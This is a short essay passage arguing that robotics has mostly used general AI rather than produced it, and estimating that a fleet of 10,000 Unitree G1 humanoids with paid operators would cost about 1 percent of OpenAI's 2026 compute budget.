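So far, robotics has used general AI much more than it has produced it. The systems with the most knowledge of the world were trained mainly on text and pictures, and robot companies adapt them. If strong AI must by definition be able to do physical work, robotics will have to supply an important part of the system, and Goldberg and Brooks give good reasons to expect that part to come late. But a robot maker would still need somebody's general model.

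Even if physical experience is necessary, robot makers might not keep their advantage for long, because robots are cheap compared with the computers that train frontier models. Unitree's G1 starts at $13,500, so 10,000 of them would cost $135 million. If people operated each one for 2,000 hours a year at $20 an hour, wages would add $400 million. Excluding repairs and better hands, the total is about 1 percent of OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 and would buy about 2,300 years of robot data a year. Robot makers would still have their engineering skill and the data from robots already at work, which a newcomer could not buy so quickly. They might supply bodies and data to general-AI companies, much as the games industry supplied chips.
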